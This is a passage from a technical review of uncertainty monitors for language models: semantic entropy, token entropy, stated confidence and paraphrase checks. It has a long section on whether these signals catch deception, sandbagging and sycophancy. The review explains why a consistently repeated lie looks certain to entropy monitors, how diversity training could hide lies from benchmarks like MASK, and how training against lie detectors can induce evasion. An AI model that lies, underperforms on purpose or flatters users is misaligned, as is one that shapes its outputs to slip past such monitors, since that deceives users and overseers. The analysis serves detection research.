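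*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, though on the model's stated confidence rather than semantic entropy. One version of the training used the majority answer as the label for both correctness and confidence. On HotpotQA, the AUROC of Qwen3-4B's stated confidence fell from 0.703 to 0.554, and its ECE rose from 0.831 to 0.853. The model was right on only about 10% of these questions, so most of the majority answers must have been wrong, and the model was trained to be confident in them. On competition mathematics problems that the model already got right 59% of the time, the same training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.158 and left AUROC at about 0.70.

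The developers of these methods know about the danger. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which also uses entropy as its reward, acknowledges that overconfidence can make the method fail catastrophically, although confidence and accuracy were usually correlated in its experiments. Zhang, Wu and colleagues train only on questions whose semantic entropy is neither very high nor very low. Skipping low-entropy questions stops training from sharpening answers that are already nearly unanimous. But the Canada example has an entropy of 1.41 bits, so such a filter would probably let it through.

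### When a monitor's score becomes a training target

If a developer rewards agreement for its own sake, the model can get the reward by making its sampled answers agree on every question, whether or not they are right. If EMPO training were carried to its limit, semantic entropy would be zero on every question, and the monitor's score would show only that the training had worked.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe how this can reinforce itself when the confidence target also comes from the model's samples. Rewarding the majority answer makes it more frequent, which then raises the confidence target. Eventually, every sample can give the same wrong answer with a confidence near 1. To prevent this, they compute the targets from a stored record of the model's earlier answers. The record starts with the untrained model's answers and moves only 1% of the way towards the current ones after each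 pass through the data. After ten passes, about 90% of it still reflects the original model. In the same comparison, using this record and replacing the yes-or-no confidence target with answer frequency gave an AUROC of 0.744 on HotpotQA.

CSR avoids this loop because its labels come from outside the model. Agreeing on "Toronto" doesn't increase the model's reward when the reference answer is "Ottawa". The monitor is therefore only as good as the references. If the reference answer to the Canada question were wrongly given as "Toronto", then at λ = 1.2 each "Toronto" sample would receive a reward of 1.51 and each "Ottawa" sample 0.86, with an average of 1.23. Because "Toronto" would earn more than the average, the model would learn to agree on the wrong city.

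Occasional mistakes of this kind may not matter much. Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the rewards for a set of mathematics answers, marking right answers wrong and wrong answers right. Flipping up to 30% of them at random made the expected update smaller but didn't change its direction. When they instead flipped 20% by a rule, choosing the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the new direction and the correct one fell to 0.29. At 31%, it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly the wrong way.

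They tested correctness rewards, not CSR, but the same reasoning should apply to CSR. Scattered typing errors in the references would mostly weaken the training. A misconception shared by many references, or a consistent bias in the judge, for example against long answers, would push the model toward that misconception or bias. As with SFT, a test that used the same references or judge would miss the problem, so a developer would need to test with independent ones.

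When labels are scarce, some researchers try to detect when the majority answer is wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a majority-vote reward is reliable only while the right answer holds the majority. Its method tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often the leader changes, and intervenes in training when these suggest trouble. But a stable, dominant answer can be a misconception, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the majority may reflect a systematic bias. *TRUER* (2026) uses a limited number of labelled questions to train a separate checker. The checker examines the leading answer, moves to the runner-up if it rejects the first, and gives no target if neither seems reliable. The labels provide some outside evidence, but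 the checker may make mistakes on unfamiliar subjects.

Even with correct labels, training can reduce accuracy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studied models trained to answer and state their confidence together. With poorly designed rewards, these models were less accurate than models trained for accuracy alone, mostly on harder questions. CSR has a similar weakness. On a question the model seldom gets right, scattered guesses reliably receive a reward of λ each, while a right answer receives more only if enough other samples agree with it (more than a sixth of them at λ = 1.2). This may partly explain why CSR lost accuracy on Qwen3-14B until Yu and colleagues reduced the weight.

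A model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood may have no internal sign that the question is unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues did not test CSR on TruthfulQA or any other set built around common misconceptions, so it is unknown whether a model that learns to vary its guesses on other questions would also begin to vary the wrong answers it repeats every time.

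## Can sample disagreement detect deception?

Sample disagreement can detect some deception, but no substantial study has tested semantic entropy on models that lie. If a model repeats the same lie in every sample, its samples agree just as they would if it were telling the truth. A model that makes up a new lie each time may contradict itself, but so may an honest model that is guessing.

### Not knowing and lying

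*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's own belief, intending someone else to accept it as true. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing is pressing it to deceive. A model that says the capital of Canada is Toronto because it learned the wrong capital is therefore inaccurate but honest. If it instead answers "Ottawa" to a plain question but tells a customer "Toronto" because its instructions favour that answer, its belief is accurate but it is lying.

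A monitor has access only to the model's statements. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory explains why a model trained by imitation gives varied answers across samples when it can't distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. The theory gives no reason to expect the same variation when the model can make that distinction but an instruction or a reward determines its output.

The two failures may also differ inside the model. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the internal features of small models by apparent function. When a model flattered the user, features linked to controlling behaviour changed more than features linked to representing facts.

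### Why a settled lie looks certain

Suppose a model knows the truth, has one lie available, and tells the lie with some fixed probability. Its semantic entropy is 1 bit if it lies half the time, 0.47 bits if it lies 90% of the time, and 0.08 bits if it lies 99% of the time. Above 50%, entropy falls as the model lies more often, so the model looks less suspicious to a monitor that flags high entropy.

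An experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows this pattern. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose between two permitted answers, under directives to lie to "rivals". As the directive went from a hint to the firmest version, the average entropy of the model's answers to rivals fell at every step, from 0.490 to 0.283. Some disagreement remained under the firmest directive, but the model could not invent a different lie each time because it had only two permitted answers.

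### Lies made up on the spot

A model can tell the same lie in every sample but invent different details to support it. The model generates each sample without seeing the others, so the details match only if it strongly favours particular ones.

One of Ren and colleagues' examples concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model under pressure to say that the rate was below 5% answers 4% in four samples, 3% in three and 4.5% in three. Grouping the answers by figure gives a semantic entropy of 1.57 bits, the same as for the confabulation about Canada's capital, but grouping them by whether they put the rate above or below 5% gives zero.

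Follow-up questions give a lying model more chances to contradict itself. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) points out that an investigator can reset a conversation with a model and replay it in different ways to look for inconsistencies. This should work better on an elaborate excuse than on a flat denial, which contains few details to contradict.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that resampling a model's answer reversed deceptive recommendations far more often than honest ones. They gave Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models with 4 to 30 billion parameters dilemmas in which honesty requires a sacrifice, and asked them to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. For each dilemma, the researchers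 drew five chains of reasoning at a temperature of 1 and checked how often the other four reversed the first recommendation. Deceptive recommendations were also less stable than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma or added noise to the model's activations.

Part of this difference would appear even if deception were not inherently unstable. When the models answered without reasoning, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. If a model chose honesty with 80% probability on every dilemma, a new sample would reverse a deceptive answer 80% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time.

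Another test in the study is less open to this objection. The researchers took pairs of reasoning chains that ended in the same answer and blended their internal states in varying proportions. In Gemma-3-12B, the answer stayed the same in all 192 blends of honest pairs but in only 161 of 192 blends of deceptive pairs. In Qwen-3-4B, the answer never changed until they added noise.

For a monitor, it matters a great deal whether a model's deception is spread thinly or concentrated. Consider two models that each deceive on 10% of questions:

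- One is always honest on 80% of questions and deceives half the time on the other 20%. Every deceptive answer comes from a question with an entropy of 1 bit, and the monitor's AUROC for deception is 0.94.
- The other is always honest on 90% of questions and always tells the same lie on the other 10%. Every question has an entropy of zero, and the AUROC is 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues' models seem closer to the first. A model firmly instructed or thoroughly trained to lie would be closer to the second. The study also measured which of two options a model recommends to someone else, so it doesn't show how stable a model's own lies are.

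### What would diversity training do to a lie?

None of the diversity-training experiments described so far included a model that lies, so we can only reason about what to expect. Suppose a model knows that Canada's capital is Ottawa but always says "Toronto". Diversity training could make its answers more varied in several ways.

| What training adds | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
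| Nothing | 10 Toronto | 0 bits |
| Varied wording | 10 phrasings of Toronto | 0 bits |
| Varied lies | 4 Toronto, 3 Montreal, 3 Vancouver | 1.57 bits |
| Occasional truth | 8 Toronto, 2 Ottawa | 0.72 bits |

Training on paraphrases would most likely make a model vary its wording. Li and colleagues found that it also made some wrong answers vary across samples, plausibly because the model was guessing about unfamiliar questions. A model that lies is familiar with the question, so this explanation gives no reason to expect its lies to vary.

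Flattening the distribution, as Soft Preference Learning does, could make a deceptive model occasionally give a truthful answer if the truth still had some probability. But as with honest errors, flattening would also lower the probability of an honest model's true answer by just as much if that answer had been equally likely, so the monitor would still give both models the same score.

Calibration with Semantic Reward is the most likely of these methods to produce varied lies, because it rewards wrong answers for disagreeing. To do so, its training questions would have to include situations in which the model tends to lie, along with correct reference answers. A developer with such data could also use it to train the model to tell the truth.

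### Tests on underperformance and flattery

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is hard to detect from sample disagreement because varied wrong answers would look more like ignorance. A monitor would correctly flag the answers as unreliable, but an operator who took the disagreement as a sign of ignorance would underestimate what the model can do.

In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Only Llama-3-8B clearly complied, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. It underperformed largely by favouring certain letters, choosing E on 51% of questions. When Cacioli rotated the options, the model's accuracy was 72% when the right answer was E and 4% when it was A.

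Across questions, the model's choice of letters became much less varied, with entropy falling from 0.972 to 0.681 on a scale where 1 means equal use of all ten. But its answers to the same question varied a lot. In a follow-up with five samples per question, the most common letter made up only 47% of them on average. Cacioli didn't repeat the sampling under honest instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether sandbagging increased disagreement. The bias towards certain letters is a useful clue, but a model that sandbagged by choosing plausible wrong answers wouldn't show it.

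The only direct test of semantic entropy on flattery is *Yes-Man*, an anonymous manuscript that used 30 prompts, two Gemma-3 models and five samples per prompt. Each prompt paired a false claim with social pressure, such as a self-described chief surgeon asking the model to confirm that the heart has three chambers. When instructed by system prompt to be submissive and agreeable, the 12-billion-parameter model endorsed about 93% of the claims and the 27-billion-parameter model about 70%. Both models corrected every claim when the system prompt instructed them to seek the truth.

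Semantic entropy was zero on most prompts either way. Flagging every answer with an entropy above 0.1 caught none of the smaller model's flattering errors and 20% of the larger one's. We would expect this if the models repeated the same lie across samples, but the experiment is too small to give more than a hint, and the system prompt encouraged agreeableness so strongly that it came close to requesting flattery.

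In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide much more data on a related question, whether disagreement among samples predicts when a model will give in to a user. They drew 100 samples per question from six open models and 50 from GPT-5.4. In a separate conversation, each model chose an answer, and a simulated user then suggested a new, wrong option. The table shows how often the models switched to that option, averaged over all seven.

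| Questions | All samples had agreed | Samples had disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Disagreement is therefore a warning sign, but many reversals occur without it. GPT-5.4's switching rates imply that about 70% of its reversals in economics were on questions where all 50 samples had agreed.

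Guo and colleagues attribute those reversals to "pure sycophancy", arguing that the model was absolutely certain beforehand. That conclusion is too strong, because post-training can make samples agree even when the model has little basis for its answer. Guo and colleagues also measured disagreement before the user's suggestion, so their results don't show whether a flattering answer varies across samples once the model starts giving it.

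*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports more encouraging results. It found that uncertainty estimates were robust to users' suggestions and suggests using them to detect sycophancy, although the estimates can get worse when users sound confident. This need not contradict the other results, because estimates can be reliable on average and still miss the cases where a model fully adopts the user's view.

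### Asking again without the pressure

A model may tell the same lie consistently in one setting but change its answer in another. *Yes-Man* uses this in a simple check that repeats the question under the truth-seeking system prompt and flags any answer that changes from agreement to correction. The check caught every error, but this was almost guaranteed because the models always told the truth under that prompt.

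MASK applies the same idea to a larger set of 1,500 examples. In each one, Ren and colleagues put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a misleading press release. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the fact is yes-or-no. A second language model extracts the position in each reply. If the neutral replies agree with each other but contradict the statement made under pressure, the benchmark records a lie. If they are inconsistent, it records "no belief", which does not count as a lie. Ten leading models of early 2025 had lie rates of 27% to 63%.

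A diversity objective could make a model's answers to the neutral questions less consistent, which would lower the recorded lie rate. Suppose a model lies under pressure on half of the examples, gives its real belief in 98% of neutral replies, and must give the same answer to all five neutral questions to count as having a belief. It meets that requirement on 90% of examples, so the benchmark records lies on 45%. If training lowers the 98% to 90%, the model meets the requirement on only 59% of examples, and the recorded lie rate falls to 30% even though the model lies just as often.

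Varied wording should do less damage, but MASK counts non-committal phrases such as "some people say" as taking no position, so training that encouraged them would also hide lies. One category of MASK would avoid the problem because, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark asks no belief questions when the prompt itself supplies the facts.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect. A developer could check for it by comparing the share of "no belief" results before and after training, and calculating the lie rate only over examples where the model showed a belief. In the calculation above, that rate stays at 50%.

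A more basic limitation is that the method works only if the model is honest under neutral questioning. If the model tells the same lie there, the benchmark will record the lie as its belief.

Another approach is to ask the model how likely its own answer is to be true. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested this on deceptive answers that models gave without being asked to deceive. For Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, low stated probabilities detected these answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88, better than the answers' token probabilities did. But the method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely when a trigger appeared. Two of these models rated their false answers about 85% likely to be true on average.

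### A signal from activations

A monitor with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, doesn't need the answers to vary. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, measures how many directions the activations spread across. The method arranges them in a matrix with one row per token and computes its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. These show how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. The score, called residual rank, is

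1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ),

averaged over the model's layers. Nyoma's hypothesis is that a model that knows the truth while stating a falsehood has more competing content in its activations, which raises the score.

To separate lying from being wrong, Nyoma trained one GPT-2 model to answer correctly except after a trigger word, and another to give only wrong answers. The first model's lies had a residual rank of 0.165, compared with 0.077 for the second model's errors. But only the first model's prompts contained the trigger word, which may explain some of the difference.

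Nyoma then asked three ordinary chat models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, to lie as part of a role-play. In all 92 pairs, the lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer to the same question. The lie also ranked higher in all 35 pairs from a bluffing game in which two of the models invented their own false answers.

This test is easier than a real monitor's task because it compares each lie with an honest answer to the same question, which an operator wouldn't normally have. Without such pairs, the smallest model's honest mistakes also scored higher than its correct answers. Prompts that ask for a lie are longer than the honest prompts, and residual rank depends on length. On one model, the gap remained after Nyoma padded the honest prompts with a repeated filler word, but repeated filler is much less varied than a real instruction. The score may therefore partly detect the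 request to lie.

The experimenter had requested almost all of the lies. Under social pressure alone, a Qwen model gave in on only one of 27 facts. Requested lies may be a poor guide to other lies. Asad and colleagues cite work by Cooney, Africa and Irving in which detectors based on activations or token probabilities performed substantially worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

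Using a detector during training carries a further risk. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that the model may become honest or may learn to evade the detector.

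## What other signals can be read from a model's outputs?

Besides disagreement between samples, an operator who can't see a model's activations can use token probabilities, answers to rephrased questions, the model's stated confidence, or comparisons with another model or an outside source. These signals differ in the resources they require and in how directly they depend on the output distribution that a diversity objective changes.

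| Signal | What the operator needs | Extra cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Shape of the token-entropy distribution | Token probabilities and a set of reference answers | Almost none |
| Raw token scores | Scores before conversion to probabilities | Several sampled answers |
| Reweighted sampling | Token probabilities and an entailment model | Several partial answers |
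| Rephrased questions | Text only | Paraphrases and an answer to each |
| Stated confidence | Text only, ideally after special training | A few tokens |
| Second model | Text only | At least one answer from the other model |
| Outside source | Text only | A search and a checker |

### Token entropy

A model already computes next-token probabilities as it generates an answer, so measuring token entropy takes almost no extra computation. Liu compared it with more computationally intensive detectors on Qwen3-14B, using all 790 TruthfulQA questions. For 40% of the questions, the model's ten samples formed a single cluster.

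| Detector | AUROC | Computation, relative to one answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average token entropy | 0.599 | 1× |
| SelfCheck with embeddings | 0.588 | 6× |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by character pairs | 0.548 | 11× |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by embeddings | 0.542 | 11× |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.427 | One extra call |

Token entropy beat both semantic entropy and SelfCheck, but only its lead over semantic entropy was statistically significant. Liu's SelfCheck may also have been a weak version, because it compared embeddings, whereas Manakul and colleagues got their best results by asking a language model whether the samples supported the answer.

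None of these detectors is much better than chance. Token entropy's advantage came mostly from the collapsed questions, where it scored 0.603 and semantic entropy can only score 0.5. On the remaining questions, token entropy scored 0.587 and semantic entropy scored 0.572. Semantic entropy did better on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which gave more varied answers. It scored 0.639 on 200 of the questions, with answers of up to 200 tokens, but Liu did not measure token entropy in that test.

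Scores also depend on the model and the grading method. In a comparison of three models, token entropy scored 0.622 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters but only 0.490 for Qwen3-14B. When Liu graded answers by word overlap instead of with a language model, the main score fell from 0.599 to 0.571.

Token entropy worked better on mathematics. Qwen3-14B solved 84.4% of 500 GSM8K problems, and the highest token entropy in each solution detected the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.724. But the length of the solution alone reached 0.849, presumably because harder problems take longer to work through, and adding entropy to length improved the AUROC by only 0.002. Answering only the half of the problems with the lowest entropy would raise the model's accuracy to 93.2%, while answering only the half with the shortest solutions would raise it to 96.0%. Length was little better than chance on TruthfulQA,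 so it isn't a general substitute.

Diversity training would shift both signals. Li and colleagues' training on paraphrases raised token entropy on right answers as well as wrong ones, and it made some answers wordier. Liu converted token entropy into a probability with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong, and this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.182 to 0.021. The curve fits only the model that supplied the answers, so an operator who had made such a conversion would have to redo it after diversity training.

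### Using cheap detectors first

Liu also arranged detectors in a cascade, ordered from least to most compute. The cascade first checks token entropy, flagging the answer if entropy is clearly high and accepting it if entropy is clearly low. Only the cases in between go on to the next detector, which measures how closely the question resembles other questions.

On 401 TruthfulQA questions, the cascade decided 57% of cases from token entropy alone and ran its second detector only on the rest. Its AUROC was 0.538, compared with 0.532 for running both detectors on every question. The cascade therefore saved computation without losing accuracy, although both scores were close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A version with a third detector reached 0.601, compared with 0.586 for token entropy alone.

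The early exit is risky when a model makes confident errors. The cascade accepts an answer with low token entropy as safe and skips the later detectors, which might have caught the error. If a diversity objective raised token entropy on every question, fewer answers would exit early and more would trigger a false alarm or a compute-heavy check, until the operator reset the thresholds.

### Raw scores and the shape of entropy

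A model may give ten identical answers to each of two questions even though it learned much more about one topic than the other. *Semantic Energy* proposes telling these cases apart using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion discards the logits' overall level, so two tokens get probabilities of 88% and 12% whether their logits are 12 and 10 or 22 and 20. The paper hypothesizes that logits are higher on subjects the model has learned well.

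The method samples several answers and groups them by meaning, like semantic entropy. The uncertainty of a cluster C is then

U(C) = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of the tokens in an answer),

summed over the answers in C, where n is the total number of samples. Since chosen tokens usually have positive logits, a larger cluster gets a lower uncertainty score, so the measure combines agreement with the level of the logits.

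The tests used Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and a Chinese set of factual questions. On questions where all samples agreed, the AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67. Across all questions, it was between 0.75 and 0.81, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for semantic entropy.

The experiments compared the method only with semantic entropy, so they don't show that logits work better than token probabilities would. In Liu's experiments, token entropy computed from a single answer scored 0.603 on collapsed questions, though the model and question set were different. Adding 10 to every logit changes the energy but leaves token entropy unchanged, so Liu is wrong to argue that all scores derived from logits must rank answers to such questions identically. It is still unknown whether the level of the logits adds useful information.

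The level may also be unstable. As the *Semantic Energy* paper acknowledges, cross-entropy loss doesn't constrain it, so its link to knowledge depends on side effects of how developers initialise and regularise the model. Any further fine-tuning could move the logits without changing any probabilities, and a threshold set beforehand would then fail. Operators also can't compute the score from the log-probabilities that some commercial services provide, because those don't include the level.

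Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, look for more information in the token entropies of a single answer. Their Calibrated Entropy Score starts with a reference collection of token entropies, ideally from correct answers. For any entropy z, F(z) is the share of reference tokens with an entropy of z or less. The score for a new answer is

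√(F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy)).

If the average exceeds 70% of the reference tokens and the highest exceeds 99%, the score is √(0.70 × 0.99), or about 0.83. One very uncertain token can therefore raise the score of an otherwise confident answer.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question sets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 pairings. The entropies of right and wrong answers had significantly different distributions in 72 of the 80 pairings, and in all 80 after the researchers subtracted the averages. But each test pooled the tokens from hundreds of answers, so even a tiny difference could be statistically significant.

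The gain in detection was small. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new score's AUROC averaged 0.665 over the eight sets, against 0.660 for a simple length-normalised entropy and 0.655 for discrete semantic entropy. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 0.678, 0.674 and 0.624, in the same order. The researchers used the same answers to build the reference and to test the score, which could have inflated its AUROC slightly. They also warn that the score works poorly on answers shorter than ten tokens, which makes it unsuitable for many of the one-word answers that sampling handles best.

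After diversity training, right answers would contain more high-entropy tokens than the old reference, so they would look suspicious. The reference is easy to replace because the answers used to build it don't need to be marked right or wrong. A version built from all of a model's answers performed as well as one built from right answers only.

### Variety that a monitor can divide out

Ordinary sampling finds alternative answers only by chance. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, force them instead, then correct for having done so. Park and Cho's steering method grew out of this work. The procedure has four steps:

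1. The model writes one answer in the usual way.
2. An entailment classifier helps to score each word by how much it matters to the meaning, and each possible replacement by how strongly it would push the meaning towards a contradiction. A third score is the probability that the language model itself gives the replacement.
3. The method makes the replacement with the best average score, deletes everything after it, and lets the model finish the sentence.
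4. It returns to the first answer and repeats this with the next-best replacement, until there are ten answers.

In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes little, so the method would sooner replace "Einstein".

As in Park and Cho's method, each answer gets a weight of p/q, where p is its probability under the model and q is its probability under the forced procedure. With some simplifying assumptions, this weight equals the probability the model gave to the forced token.

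Suppose a model answers "Ottawa", and the method forces "Toronto" as an alternative, which had a probability of 2%. The alternative is weighted by the model's own probability, so if "Ottawa" keeps a weight of 1, "Toronto" gets 0.02. The semantic entropy is then about 0.14 bits, whereas counting both answers equally would give 1 bit.

Aichberger and colleagues tested their method on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, drawing ten answers per question. Compared with ordinary sampling scored with the same entropy formula, the method raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.10 on TruthfulQA and by less than 0.01 on TriviaQA. On CoQA, AUROC barely changed, although the method found 74% more semantic clusters. Finding more meanings helps only if, after weighting, they are more common on questions the model gets wrong than on those it gets right.

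The TruthfulQA gains also depend on a strict definition of a correct answer, which required an answer's word-overlap score with a true reference to exceed its score with a false one by at least 0.5. These fairly weak models may have produced few such answers, which would make the AUROC less precise. The method did need 15% to 33% less computation than ordinary sampling, because it keeps the start of the first answer each time.

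This correction works because the monitor has access to both p and q. Diversity training changes p itself. The trained model's probabilities don't show which part of the variety in its outputs comes from uncertainty and which part comes from the training, so the monitor can't divide out the added part.

An operator who kept the earlier model could use its probabilities to reweight the new model's samples. Suppose the earlier model gave the answer "Ottawa" 90% of the time and "Toronto" 10%, and training changed this to 75% and 25%. Weighting each "Ottawa" sample by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 and each "Toronto" sample by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 restores the old proportions and lowers semantic entropy from 0.81 bits to 0.47.

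This correction recovers the original model's uncertainty, which may not be what the operator wants. In Li and colleagues' Broncos example, the original model gave almost no probability to the varied colours that the trained model named, so their weights would be close to zero and the correction would discard the disagreement that made the error visible. The correction also becomes unreliable for long answers, because each weight is a product of ratios, one for each token, and a few samples can dominate the total.

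### Asking the question another way

Rewording a question can expose an error that a model repeats whenever it sees the original wording. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write three paraphrases of each question, sample eight answers to each paraphrase, and compute the entropy over the meanings of all 24 answers. They also introduce a better way to group answers by meaning, combining exact matches, embeddings and an entailment classifier.

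Most of the improvement came from the grouping. The table shows AUROCs averaged over six pairings of a model (Llama3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-14B) and a question set.

| Questions | Ordinary grouping | Improved grouping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | 0.705 | 0.773 |
| Paraphrases | 0.696 | 0.789 |

With ordinary grouping, paraphrasing helped in three of the six cases and hurt in the other three. This is weak support for a method that requires 24 answers and up to 276 comparisons between them.

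In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used rephrasing to sort errors by type. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, then repeated each question with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. They called an error a "semantic illusion" if any version produced the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none did and the model never expressed doubt. This terminology is nearly the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues', so "recoverable" and "persistent" are clearer names here.

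With ten paraphrases, 62% of errors were recoverable, 36% were persistent, and in 2% the model expressed doubt. An error counts as recoverable if the model answers at least one paraphrase correctly, but for the typical recoverable question, the model was right on only 13% to 17% of paraphrases. A majority vote over the paraphrases would therefore usually be wrong, though the answers would disagree with each other.

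A persistent error isn't necessarily consistent. If a model names a different wrong city each time, Kim and colleagues would call the error persistent because the model never gets the answer right, but semantic entropy would easily detect it. This may be why the seven uncertainty-based detectors they tested missed persistent and recoverable errors about equally often, at 34% and 36%.

Adding an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" had a much larger effect. Persistent errors fell from 36% of all errors to 4%, while errors where the model expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%. So a model may admit ignorance if invited to, even when its usual answer sounds certain. But an error counted as one with doubt if the model expressed doubt even once, under any of the conditions. The figures also cover only questions the model got wrong, so they don't show how often the same instruction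 would make it doubt an answer it knew. The detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained.

A diversity objective could easily distort a score that pools answers from all the paraphrases. Suppose one model always answers "Ottawa" to two phrasings of a question and "Toronto" to a third, while another answers "Ottawa" two-thirds of the time and "Toronto" otherwise, whatever the phrasing. The pooled entropy is 0.92 bits for both, but only the first model is sensitive to wording. An operator can separate them by subtracting the average entropy within each phrasing, which leaves 0.92 bits for the first model and zero for the second. This subtraction would also mostly remove variety that training added equally to every phrasing.

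Another option is to take only the model's most probable answer to each paraphrase, with the temperature near zero. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases gave fairly stable labels this way. Flattening the output distribution should affect this check less than it affects repeated sampling, because flattening usually doesn't change the most probable answer. Training that does change that answer, as in the Broncos example, would still affect the check.

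### Stated confidence

A model can also state how likely its answer is to be right, but without special training this number is often a poor guide. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) reports that on TriviaQA, the confidence stated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.82 for agreement between samples.

Reinforcement learning can improve the number by rewarding the model for stating it accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the reward is

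c − (q − c)².

A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. If an answer has a probability p of being right, stating a confidence of p maximizes the average reward, which is then p². Since p² rises with p, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

That isn't true of every accuracy score for probabilities. If the second term were the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. An answer sure to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0, so the model would score higher by deliberately answering wrongly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the logarithm but avoid this problem by fixing the answer first and training only the tokens that state the confidence.

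RLCR worked well in its own tests. On HotpotQA questions with some supporting passages removed, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after ordinary RLVR, with nearly the same accuracy. Its AUROC after RLCR was 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 from the RLVR model's token probabilities for its answers. On six other question sets, RLCR had the higher AUROC, 0.68 against 0.60.

Yu and colleagues compared both methods with semantic entropy on the original models, averaging AUROC over four question sets:

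| Model | Semantic entropy, original model | Stated confidence, RLCR | Stated confidence, Rewarding Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.747 | 0.702 | 0.777 |
| Qwen | 0.788 | 0.703 | 0.760 |
| Mistral | 0.743 | 0.675 | 0.802 |

RLCR's confidence scores ranked answers less well than semantic entropy did on all three models. Rewarding Doubt did better on two of them, but Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open fell from 42% to 19%. The method isn't supposed to change the answers, but the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, so training the confidence can change the answers too.

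A model's stated confidence also depends on more than its answer. Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with RLCR and sampled several responses that gave the same answer. The stated confidence varied widely between them and didn't track how many of the samples agreed. Even for a single fixed answer, the model gave substantial probability to several different confidence values. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR makes confidence more consistent between responses with the same answer, but a lot of variation could still remain. Averaging over many responses would help, but it would give up the main advantage of stated confidence, which is that it needs only one response.

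A model's stated confidence is part of its output, so a diversity objective could make it vary too. If a model outputs "90%" with probability 0.7 and "50%" with probability 0.3, the average is 78%. At a sequence temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40, and the average falls to 74%, although the model has lost no knowledge about the question. Reading only the most probable number would avoid this particular shift.

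Stated confidence has a clear advantage for a model with varied outputs because it applies to a particular answer, whereas semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question. If a user asks where to buy a wallet, the model can suggest Fossil in one sample and Coach in another, and report high confidence in both.

### Comparing different models

A second model can reveal an error that the first repeats in every sample, unless both models make it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently shared only about a tenth of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

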